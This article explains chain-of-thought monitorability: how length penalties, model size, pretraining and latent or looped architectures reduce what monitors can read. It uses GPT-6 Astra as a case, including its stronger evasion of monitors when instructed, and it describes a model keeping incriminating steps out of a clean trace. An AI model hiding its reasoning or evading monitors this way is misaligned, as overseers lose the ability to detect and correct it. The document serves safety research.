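One explanation is that short traces were already more likely to admit the hint's influence, and the penalty produced more of them. Feron and his colleague tested this on Qwen3-4B by grouping traces by length and using the original model's admission rate in each group to calculate what its overall rate would have been with the trained model's mix of lengths. At the strongest penalty, the change in lengths left about 59% of the increase unexplained. Traces of the same length were more likely to admit the hint's influence after training than before.

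They also asked the models whether the hint had been a significant input, phrasing the question in two opposite ways to cancel out any tendency to say yes. The model trained with the penalty more often acknowledged using the hint, even when reading a trace written by the original model. This suggests that the training changed more than the style of the reasoning, though they found no convincing explanation for the effect.

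Admitting reliance on the hint may be the shortest route to the hinted answer. "The professor says A, so A" takes a few tokens, while an independent-looking argument for A might take hundreds. A model that habitually takes short routes would write fewer such arguments. Feron and his colleague, after reading the traces, suggest instead that some models go back and forth between the correct answer and the hinted one, and can stop only by citing the hint. In the model trained without a penalty, traces with more backtracking admitted the hint's influence more often when length was held constant. But the penalty reduced backtracking during the mathematics training, so backtracking can't be the whole explanation.

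### What the training left out

The training problems contained no hints or opportunities to cheat, so the penalty shortened correct mathematics in which there was nothing to disclose. The experimenters then tested the model on a different task, measuring how a general habit of brevity carries over. Their experiment never created the situation in the worked example above, where the model loses reward during training for explaining why it followed a hint. A developer who applies a length penalty in coding environments with flawed tests would create that situation many times.

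The strength of the length penalty could also affect the admission rate. Feron and his colleague cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length and couldn't go much further without damaging the model's abilities. Both before and after training, admissions were most common at about the same trace length and less common in shorter traces. If a stronger penalty pushed most traces below that length, the admission rate might start to fall.

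The task also determines how much a longer trace would help. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many traces omit a hint because they are incomplete, not because they misrepresent the reasoning. A trace compresses a large internal computation into a few sentences and has to leave things out. They tested this by drawing many traces for each question and estimating the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

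faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that ended in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure approached 0.9 with 16 traces for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra traces hardly raised the figure for any of the three models. The limited space in a trace might therefore explain some missing mentions of a professor's opinion, but probably not those of the other two kinds of hint.

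These figures overstate how useful the traces are to a monitor, which normally gets one trace per answer. A model that mentions a hint in only 10% of its traces will mention it at least once in 16 traces about 81% of the time. A developer could generate and monitor 16 traces for every answer, but that would cost far more than the shortening saved.

### Shortcuts that the trace does and doesn't reveal

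Two smaller tests in *Side effects of length penalty in RL* show how brevity can change what a model does. In one, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one. Before training, it went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the length penalty, it was right 84% of the time. The drop is about 2.3 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely but possible cause. In half of the wrong cases, the model had decided at the start of its trace, where a monitor could read it, to check whole paragraphs, and it found no errors.

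In the other test, the model had to turn a method in a piece of code into a separate function and return the complete revised code. On two tasks, the most heavily penalised version often stopped copying the code after the point where it had removed the method. The missing part needed no changes. When the experimenters rearranged the code so that a later method needed an edit, the model included it. A language model that read the traces couldn't detect the decision to leave code out, because the traces never mentioned it.

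The omission is easy to find by comparing the output with the original code. The penalty also covered the answer as well as the trace, so the model had a direct incentive to return less code. Still, the length penalty produced a shortcut that did not show in the trace. This shortcut is closer to what developers want monitors to catch than the influence of an opinion in a quiz question, and experiments that used only hints would have missed it.

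Shortening traces can also change other behaviour. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compressed the reasoning of models of several sizes and often found that this made them less safe, more prone to hallucination or less reliable across languages. The damage varied with the method. Feron and his colleague saw no clear change in hallucination on 100 ordinary chat requests, but found more terse refusals on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. Their study used only one kind of penalty, so it doesn't contradict the broader comparison. Zeng and colleagues explain that training for brevity modifies the same weights that hold a model's safety training, and that preserving accuracy doesn't guarantee that other behaviour is preserved.

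### Stopping sooner or writing more densely

A trace can become shorter because the model stops earlier or because it packs the same work into fewer tokens. A model that stops earlier may skip a final check, but the steps it writes remain readable. With denser writing, a reader may be unable to follow the trace even when it includes every step. In the coin-flip experiment in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, for example, a length penalty led to ambiguous abbreviations.

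A token count doesn't show whether a shortened trace just stops earlier or is also written differently. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) distinguish the two by pairing runs on the same question and comparing them at the same point in the reasoning. They tested a prompt that states Qwen3-14B's token limit, and the trained effort settings of the two gpt-oss models, on 198 difficult science questions and 500 from a broader test. The same design would work for studying monitorability. If a monitor does equally well on the first 500 tokens of a normal trace and of a shortened one, the lost evidence was in the part the model no longer writes, but if it does worse on the shortened one, the writing itself has changed.

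### Ways of shortening that might cost less

Removing repetition is the safest first step in shortening traces, since repeated steps give a monitor little new information. BlueLM's developers multiply the reward for the answer by a coefficient that penalises repeated patterns, separately from their length reward. The coefficient does not penalise a sentence that appears once, so a model can still explain why it followed a hint. But it would not shorten a trace that is long but varied.

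A developer can also penalize only the tokens beyond a threshold. If a penalty of 0.0001 per token starts at 2,500 tokens, a correct 2,000-token trace earns a reward of 1 with or without its 300-token explanation, so the model has no incentive to delete it. On a harder problem with a 3,000-token trace, the model would again gain 0.03 by deleting the explanation. The threshold therefore has to depend on the problem and leave room for a readable explanation in addition to the necessary steps.

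Existing conditional length penalties are designed to protect accuracy, and may not leave room for text that only a monitor needs. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, propose "lazy" penalties that shorten reasoning only once the model gets answers right. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes penalties that are more lenient on long responses and others that change with the model's accuracy. These methods protect text that the answer needs, but once the model is accurate, they don't protect the rest.

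More precise methods could make this problem worse. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores each step by how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer, then puts most of the penalty on low-scoring steps. It reports traces that are 64.3% shorter on average and accuracy that is 5.7% higher. Suppose one step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, and the next explains why the model relies on a source and leaves the probability at 0.6. The explanation scores zero and receives the larger penalty. Such a method finds optional text, where propensity appears, more reliably than a flat length penalty does.

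Massoli and colleagues penalize each token according to its surprisal under an ordinary language model, instead of penalizing every token equally. On one small model, this cut traces by about 24% and raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.5 points. The scheme would probably penalize private abbreviations heavily, because an ordinary model would assign them low probability, and that could help keep traces readable. But it would also penalize an unexpected admission more than a conventional justification, which could make monitoring harder. The experiments measured accuracy and length, so both effects on monitoring remain predictions.

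Another option is to make the traces more monitorable again after compression, as the mutual-information reward did for one compressed model. A developer could also measure monitorability at each level of compression and keep the model with the shortest traces that still passes. Feron and his colleague came close to this by testing successive versions of their models, though only with hints and two follow-up questions. A fuller test would include tasks where the model can cheat during training and measure false alarms as well as detections.

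Such a test also needs a comparison run without the penalty, because ordinary training changes response length too. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, training without the penalty (α = 0) shortened the 7B model's answers on MATH500 by about 17% and made a smaller model's answers on GSM8K almost twice as long.

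## How model size, reasoning effort and pretraining change what gets written down

A trace can also get shorter without any length penalty, because a stronger model needs fewer written steps for the same task. To compute 17 × 24, a weak model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them, while a stronger model just writes 408.

Stronger models can also leave out steps that a monitor needs to see. Suppose a coding agent can make a failing test pass by changing a configuration file. A weak model may have to work out in writing how the testing software uses that file, so a monitor can read the plan as it develops. A stronger model may recognise the trick as soon as it opens the file, and write only that it will update the configuration.

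A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do without writing any intermediate reasoning. Larger models usually have more of it because they tend to have more and wider layers.

Better pretraining also seems to help models reason without writing the reasoning down. Developers track pretraining with perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of unfamiliar text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Human writing often gives a result without the working, so a model with low perplexity on such text may have to do some of the working in its layers. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* that improved pretraining has made models much smarter even when they use no verbalised reasoning. OpenAI's November 2026 study of monitorability across the model lifecycle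 also links pretraining to this ability.

A year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) had listed four threats to monitoring: drift away from readable English, optimisation pressure on the trace, indirect effects of optimisation, and a move to latent reasoning. Improvement in the base model (the model after pretraining) doesn't fit neatly under any of them. It is also harder to avoid. A developer can leave a length penalty out of the reward without giving up much, but few developers would choose to make their base model worse.

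### OpenAI's experiment with model size

In its 2025 monitorability study, OpenAI tested whether larger models are harder to monitor. The researchers had reasons to expect either result. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations. But a smaller model may write a confused chain of thought, which is also hard to monitor.

The researchers trained a family of models, increasing depth and width together, with the largest using about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. They measured capability as the average pass rate on graduate-level science questions, a mathematics competition and programming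 contests. They measured monitorability as g-mean² on their own suite.

The researchers compared models at equal capability, estimating values between the effort levels they had measured. Comparing them at the same effort would have been misleading, because the larger models would also have solved more problems. A small model that reasons for a long time can solve as many problems as a large one that reasons briefly, and the comparison shows which of the two leaves more evidence for a monitor.

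In general, the small model at high effort was easier to monitor. Models also became more monitorable as their traces got longer. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability after training with a higher limit on response length. These results are compatible because that limit changed what the model learned, while OpenAI's effort settings change how much a finished model writes.

OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the pattern. The medium-sized model was noticeably less regular than the others. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so a small model that matches a large one on contest problems might do much worse on unfamiliar work. Choosing the small model would then have a bigger drawback than the experiment suggests.

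In the same study, OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially harm monitoring, but warned that much larger runs might.

### What the smaller model costs

The small model uses more tokens, but each one costs less. This table uses invented figures to show how the cost works for one task that both models can do.

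| | Small model, high effort | Large model, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 10,000 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Cost of writing the trace | $0.020 | $0.015 |
| Cost of a monitor reading it at $2 per million | $0.020 | $0.003 |
| Total | $0.040 | $0.018 |
| Speed | 200 tokens per second | 100 tokens per second |
| Waiting time | 50 seconds | 15 seconds |

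Without a monitor, the small model costs a third more than the larger one. Adding a monitor raises that to more than twice as much, because the monitor has to read the longer trace. At these prices, the small model would be cheaper overall only if it could do the task in fewer than 4,500 tokens. The user also waits more than three times as long, a delay that OpenAI mentions but leaves out of its comparison.

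In return, the monitor gets nearly seven times as much text. That probably isn't worth 2.2 cents for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it might be for a company whose agent can change its payroll system.

A developer could instead spend the extra money on letting the large model reason for longer. OpenAI found that this gives slightly more capability than using the same computation on the small model, but much less monitorability. The monitorability tax of choosing the small model includes both the extra computation and the small loss of capability.

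A developer can switch to a smaller model only for tasks that model can do at some level of effort. The main attraction of a new flagship model is often that it can do work no earlier or smaller model could. For that work, the developer can raise the flagship's effort setting but can't switch to a smaller model.

### Asking for more text afterwards

Longer traces help the monitor even when the model writes the extra text after it has answered. OpenAI kept the prompt, trace and answer in the model's context and asked a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor could then read both the model's reasoning about the question and its reply.

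Follow-up questions improved monitorability on average across o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, especially when the original trace came from a low effort setting. Asking the same question several times improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the replies, which revealed less than the models' reasoning.

Follow-up questions are cheaper than making every trace long, because a developer can ask them only about suspicious cases. At the invented prices above, a 1,000-token follow-up from the large model costs $0.010, so using one in 5% of cases adds an average of $0.0005 per task, ignoring the cost of rereading the context. But the saving depends on knowing which cases to question, and a developer might not question a short trace with nothing suspicious in it. OpenAI calls the results preliminary.

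A developer can also give the monitor more reasoning effort. With o4-mini as the agent, this improved the monitor's score faster when it could read the trace than when it saw only actions and answers, though extra effort can't recover evidence that is missing from what the monitor reads.

Training might restore some of the reasoning missing from the traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that its mutual-information objective increased how much of the reasoning the traces covered, even in models whose traces had not been degraded beforehand. The experiments used models prepared for the purpose. It remains open whether the method would work on the naturally short traces of a stronger model, and whether its gains are compatible with concise reasoning. If they aren't, the developer would have to accept longer traces again.

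### How much models can do without a trace

Pachocki argues that if developers don't supervise the reasoning trace, they can use it to monitor exactly the capability that comes from reasoning. The trace gives no assurance about bad behaviour that the model can manage without it.

Suppose one model solves 30% of a set of tasks without written reasoning and 80% with it. The model needs written reasoning for half the tasks. If its successor solves 60% without written reasoning and 90% with it, the successor needs it for only 30% of the tasks. The successor is more capable in both conditions, but a smaller share of the tasks it can solve requires written reasoning.

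The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well models solve competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. It reports the results as a time horizon, which is the length of problem, in human working time, that a model solves half the time. AISI estimated a horizon of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which is more than eight times as long. OpenAI published these results in Astra's system card.

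AISI warns that the estimate may be inflated by contamination, meaning that the test problems, or close copies of them, were in Astra's training data. Contamination is especially worrying when a model has to answer immediately, because it can recall an answer without working it out. The test would then measure Astra's memory rather than its ability to reason silently.

OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion, though the card gives no comparable figure. With reasoning turned off, Astra could do a greatly expanded set of tasks. Some of these required an immediate number, so the model could not have moved its working into the answer or into the text it sends to tools. OpenAI says that monitoring a model in this mode effectively means monitoring only its actions, and it has no current plans to offer the mode to users.

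Competition problems are short to state and have one checkable answer, while sabotage in a company's network would involve reading files, trying things and reacting to the results. A 30-minute horizon in competition mathematics therefore does not mean Astra can silently plan half an hour of sabotage. But each tool call gives the model new text to work from, so it doesn't need to hold the whole plan in a single pass.

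*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, raises a different objection to treating the no-CoT horizon as a boundary. It compares the model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read, but who can still use it for train times and the price of eggs as long as the purpose is left out. A model could likewise write down harmless intermediate results and keep only the incriminating step in its activations. It could then leave a clean trace on tasks well beyond its no-CoT horizon, because the horizon is measured with no notes at all and would understate what the model can do with harmless ones.

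### GPT-6 Astra under ordinary conditions

Astra is the clearest example so far of a frontier model whose reasoning traces have become less useful to a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among the seven most important things to know about the launch. In the tests described here, the developers did not ask the model to hide anything.

OpenAI ran its monitorability suite on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol also acting as the monitor. When the monitor read only the trace, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed as traces got longer. When it saw only actions and outputs, it did consistently better on Astra. When it could read everything, as OpenAI's production monitor does, it again did worse on Astra at most output lengths, so Astra's more revealing actions didn't make up for its less revealing trace.

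Part of the improvement in the action-only scores was real. On GPQA Encoded and the health queries about a patient's opinion, Astra acknowledged the intervention in its final answers more often than Sol did. Oddly, in its traces on the health queries, Astra gave reasons that seemed independent of the patient's opinion. For some of these questions, a monitor would have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning.

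The size of the decline depends on how one matches the two models. When both run at medium effort, Astra writes much shorter traces than Sol, leaves more of them empty or almost empty, and scores lower in almost every environment. This comparison is the relevant one for a developer who replaces Sol with Astra and keeps the same setting. Much of the difference disappears when one compares traces of equal length. On most tests, Astra's writing is only slightly less informative per token, or no less informative.

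The results also vary by task. The gap largely closes at longer lengths in ShadeArena, in a set of impossible coding tasks, and in health queries with missing evidence. Among short traces that contain some text, Astra is no worse than Sol on the missing-evidence queries and only slightly worse in ShadeArena, but it remains worse on the impossible coding tasks. OpenAI attributes the gap on the coding tasks mostly to the monitor's threshold for treating a trace as suspicious, and partly to Astra's milder descriptions of its workarounds.

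Astra scores lower on the patient-opinion queries and a test of destructive actions even when its traces are long, so raising the effort setting would not be enough for these tasks. On other tasks, raising it would probably recover most of the score lost with a trace-only monitor, but would use more tokens. It might help less with a monitor that reads everything, because Astra's score with that monitor is also lower at the longest output lengths.

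Small differences on single tests deserve little weight. Astra scored slightly higher than Sol on long traces in a test of whether agents wait for a user's consent. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that most of the misses came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader. In some, the user had given approval in a later message that the monitor could not see. OpenAI reports results on tests of this kind with as few as three cases of the behaviour, where a single miss lowers the true positive rate from 100% to 67%.

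AISI tested the legibility of Astra's reasoning mainly on single replies, but it has preliminary evidence that the model may write less legibly in the later turns of a long task. Agents do most of their consequential work in long tasks, so this could matter more than the single-reply result.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, the model evaded monitors more successfully than Sol. The GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades them even more successfully in some tests.

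### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a statement in which Korbak attributes the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and rules out direct pressure on the trace and changes in architecture as causes. In the system card, OpenAI makes a similar but narrower argument about controllability. It is fairly confident that no significant reward acted directly on the traces, and quite confident that architecture does not explain the increase in controllability. It found that the increase correlates with capability without chain-of-thought.

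According to the commentary, capability explains a large part of the decline but probably not all of it. Its main argument is that the trend predicts a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes for a model of Astra's general ability, while AISI's estimate is 30.9 minutes, at least three times as long. The commentary calls the unexplained part "dark matter".

This argument depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If contamination produced much of the jump, there is less to explain. But the commentary's expectation already accounts for Astra being a more capable model, so OpenAI can't answer the argument just by saying Astra is more intelligent. OpenAI would need to explain why silent reasoning improved so much more than other abilities.

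In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had less control after additional post-training. Astra's control instead rose during reinforcement learning, which Korbak says did not happen with earlier models. This reversal also suggests that something in the training changed, in addition to the model's strength, though it doesn't explain why so many of Astra's traces are short or empty.

According to the commentary, monitorability also fell mainly on tests where a model might have something to hide, namely destructive actions, ShadeArena and the health queries. On other tests, it stayed almost perfect or close to Sol's. The commentary notes that capability gains alone could still produce this pattern.

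Brevity is a more innocent explanation for the pattern. Several of these tests depend on whether the model writes an optional sentence, such as a remark that the patient's opinion affected the answer, and a model that writes less will omit such sentences first. The ShadeArena result fits this explanation better than deliberate concealment, since the gap there largely closes when Astra writes as much as Sol.

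The commentary suggests other causes that OpenAI might have missed. Pretraining data may now include many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' traces, and Astra could have learned from them. Training could also have accidentally applied a reward to the traces, which the commentary says happened at Anthropic. Astra also makes limited use of recurrent depth, which lets a model run some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token. This is another possible cause, though OpenAI considers its effect small.

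Besides intelligence, Pachocki blames the decline in monitorability on better pretraining and models' growing ability to reason about and manipulate their own reasoning. He also points out that agents now mix their reasoning with tool calls and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between the text they grade and the text they leave alone. If this contributes much to the decline, developers could address it, for instance by separating messages from reasoning more strictly.

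An experiment like the one OpenAI ran in 2025 could help to settle whether capability is the whole cause. If it is, increasingly strong base models put through the same reinforcement learning should lose monitorability along a smooth curve, and Astra should be on that curve. If Astra falls well below it, OpenAI can change one part of Astra's training at a time and see what closes the gap. Only OpenAI can do this for Astra, and it is expensive at frontier scale.

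The commentary expresses hope that OpenAI is wrong, because a mistake in training can be found and corrected. If the decline comes only from models getting better, every developer that improves its base model will see it, including those that have put no pressure on their reasoning traces.

### Shared limits

A company that holds back to keep its traces readable may lose customers to one that doesn't, so several people at OpenAI want developers to accept limits together. Pachocki proposes turning voluntary policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime.

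Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, asks more specifically for shared bounds on monitorability, in a statement that *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. He argues that the same amount of misalignment is more dangerous in a more capable model, so developers need better monitoring to bound it. He also thinks monitoring will soon hold back responsible development, and that there may be little time to agree on what is acceptable.

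OpenAI promises in Astra's card not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the card doesn't state the limit. The commentary calls this commitment vague and says OpenAI should state it more prominently and specify its limits.

Pachocki's essay does not specify what a safety bar should measure, and each obvious candidate has problems. A minimum monitorability score would be the most direct measure. But the score depends on the reasoning effort setting, so a developer could pass at a setting that produces long traces and then sell the model at one that produces short traces. The rule would have to apply to the settings that customers use.

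A limit on perplexity would apply much earlier. A developer can measure perplexity with little compute during pretraining, before the model has learned to reason in a trace, and the measurement doesn't require any examples of misbehaviour. But perplexity figures from different companies aren't directly comparable, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total surprisal of 2,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4. If the other uses 800 tokens, its perplexity is e^2.5 ≈ 12.2. Measuring surprisal per character would solve this, but auditors would still have to keep the test passages out of every company's training data.

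A more serious objection is that perplexity measures nearly everything a base model learns. A binding limit strict enough to hold back silent reasoning would also hold back knowledge, translation and coding, so it would amount to a cap on pretraining. It could also miss silent reasoning that comes from later training or a new architecture. Perplexity may still be useful as a warning sign that a model needs closer testing.

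Limiting no-CoT capability would be more precise, because it would restrict what a model can do out of a monitor's sight without penalising what it can do with a readable trace. The developer would have to give auditors access to the model with its reasoning turned off, since OpenAI doesn't plan to offer that setting to the public. The auditors would also need new problems for every test to avoid contamination, including problems from outside mathematics. This kind of testing is far from routine. When AISI tested Astra, it had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of the model's monitorability as an agent.

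## Reasoning that is never written down: latent and recurrent architectures

Better pretraining lets models do more without a written chain of thought, but they still have to write out any reasoning that takes more sequential steps than their layers can perform. Some newer architectures relax that limit by feeding a model's internal vectors back into its first layer, or by running some of its layers several times before each token. Such latent reasoning could reduce the need for a written chain of thought much faster than improvements in base models have.

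### Why an ordinary transformer has to write

As Korbak and colleagues argue, an ordinary transformer has to write out long reasoning because a result can return from a high layer to a low one only as a token. Suppose a 60-layer model reaches a useful intermediate result at layer 40 while working on its 99th token. When it works on the 100th, only layers 41 to 60 can use that result. To build on it with all 60 layers, the model has to write it out as a token.

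Doing more parallel work within each layer of a transformer doesn't remove the limit, because in some tasks each step needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use complexity theory to make this more precise. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently step by step can't be solved by any shallow circuit of reasonable size. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. This suggests that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning before it writes a token.

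A token also carries far less information than the vector that produced it. One example model in the same paper has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token conveys at most about 17 bits. Its internal vectors have 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. A model can't make precise use of every bit, but the difference helps explain why researchers want to feed the vector back into the model as well.

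### Feeding vectors back into the model

Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method from Meta, replaces written reasoning steps with vectors. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) describes a model that switches between two modes. In language mode, it writes tokens as usual. In latent mode, it takes the final-layer vector it would normally use to produce the next token and feeds it straight back in as its next input. It does this for several steps before returning to language mode.

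The model learns to do this in stages from written solutions. At each stage, training replaces one more written step with one or more vectors. With one vector per step, a four-step solution becomes four vectors followed by the answer. The training objective encourages each vector to help predict the reasoning that comes next, not to encode the sentence it replaced.

Coconut saves computation because a vector can replace a whole sentence. If a written step takes 20 tokens, the model needs 20 passes through its layers to write it, but only one to produce a vector. Training is harder, though, because Coconut has to compute each vector before it can compute the next, whereas an ordinary transformer can learn from every position in an existing text at once. The paper leaves more efficient training to future research.

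According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a related method called CODI trains a model to produce the right answer and also to match its internal states, at certain points, to those of a teacher that reasons in words. The paper studies both methods in models with up to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than current frontier models.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a newer design in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. They point out that an ordinary model discards its top-layer vector after choosing a token. Their model still writes the token, but also combines it with the vector and feeds the result into the first layer. A small learned component controls how the two mix. To keep training efficient, they introduce the feedback only late in pretraining.

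Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens. These models matched or approached the performance of ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and the feedback added almost no computation per generated token. If the gain holds at larger sizes, a developer could get a similar model from roughly two thirds of the training text.

A full-bandwidth transformer still produces a readable trace, which could make monitoring seem more reliable than it is. The vector it passes from one token to the next can carry a calculation while the text is about something else or covers only part of that calculation.

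*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), a successor from November, lets the model read the outputs of individual parts of its layers from the previous position, as well as the final vector. The paper argues that the final vector preserves information about the model's probabilities that a single word loses. For example, a model that gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45% might write only "left", while the vector can also show how close the choice was.

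### Looping the layers

The best-known looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, is Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its opening layers turn the input into vectors. A middle block combines these vectors with a working state, which starts as random numbers, to produce an updated state, then runs again on the updated state and the same vectors. After the last pass, the model produces a token.

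Because every pass uses the same weights, the model can do more computation without storing more parameters. Its operator can also choose the number of passes. Huginn's developers trained it with an average of 32 passes, ran it with up to 64, and reported significantly better performance with more computation. More recent looped models use fewer passes. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two.

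Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The saving depends on what the looped model is compared with, because running a block four times takes about four times as much computation as running it once. A looped model saves computation only if it performs well enough to replace a larger model or writes fewer tokens. In small pretraining experiments, a looped version of GPT matched or outperformed models with nearly twice as many parameters with the same compute budget.

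A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between one word and the next. Raschka expects that a model that makes more passes may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, and notes that making a model larger would have the same effect.

### Counting the unwritten steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "opaque serial depth" for the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret, such as a written token.

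In a simplified count, each run through a layer is one step. An ordinary 60-layer model has 60 steps between readable tokens. If the model runs 20 of those layers four times and the other 40 once, it has 40 + 20 × 4 = 120 steps. A model that feeds 100 vectors back through all 60 layers before writing anything has 100 × 60 = 6,000 steps.

The formal measure of depth counts basic operations rather than layers, since developers can draw the boundaries between layers in different places. Each operation takes at most two numbers, and operations that run in parallel add only one step to the depth. For instance, a model can add eight numbers in three steps by adding four pairs, then two pairs of results, and then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, and most of the computation in a transformer consists of very large sums.

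Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the size of the internal vectors, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. With vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations. The table applies this figure to the three designs.

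| Design | Simplified count | Approximate formal depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers | 60 | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, 20 of them run four times | 120 | 10,320 |
| 100 vectors fed back through 60 layers | 6,000 | 516,000 |

Making an ordinary model wider barely changes its depth. Doubling the vector size adds four operations per layer, or 240 for the 60-layer model, which is less than 5% of its depth. Google DeepMind calculated that Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,662, compared with 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, so 27 times as many parameters brings only about 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, which vector feedback could exceed within a few tokens.

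The formal measure also depends on what a network computes, not on how the developer runs it. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has only moderately higher depth than a transformer. It normally passes a hidden state from each token to the next, which looks like unlimited recurrence, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can run largely in parallel. The definition uses the shallowest suitable circuit, and it limits the circuit's size because otherwise a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow model.

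Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. Google DeepMind's automatic calculator takes a few seconds and gives results about 28% higher than careful hand calculations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth is also misleadingly high because the model performs a long series of operations that each take very little compute. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition of depth.

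### What counts as readable

Calculating the depth requires deciding which parts of the computation people can interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether someone can use a part to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training mainly taught the model to imitate human text in that part.

Sheffield and colleagues developed their version at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They count a token as readable if the model learned its meaning from human-understandable material and the developer hasn't since repurposed it to carry another kind of data. A method called abstract chain of thought fails this test because it adds new symbols to the vocabulary and lets the model give them whatever meaning is useful. The outputs are still separate tokens, but the new symbols start with no human meaning.

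The rule would also cover a model trained to convert its vectors into long passages of text, then back into vectors before the next step. If the passages preserved nearly all the information in the vectors, the system would work much like Coconut while appearing to reason in English. Sheffield and colleagues would count those passages as opaque.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change a model's opaque serial depth, even if it makes the trace unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues defined the measure this way so that developers can calculate it before training. As a result, a model with clear traces can have the same score as one with garbled traces. Opaque serial depth is a limit on the sequential reasoning a model can leave unwritten, so developers still need monitorability tests to measure how much it does leave unwritten.

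Opaque reasoning has no clear limit if a model can store vectors in a permanent memory, read and process them in a later session, and store the results, because it can then continue across any number of sessions. Text diffusion models, which revise many tokens at once over a series of drafts, have a low depth if they pass only text between drafts and a high one if they also pass vectors, as Google's DiffusionGemma does. Even when the depth is low, the drafts may not explain the reasoning the way a step-by-step trace does.

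### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn's article describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless", noting that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

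Pachocki replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring and had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. Sheffield and colleagues also quote his most specific claim, that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

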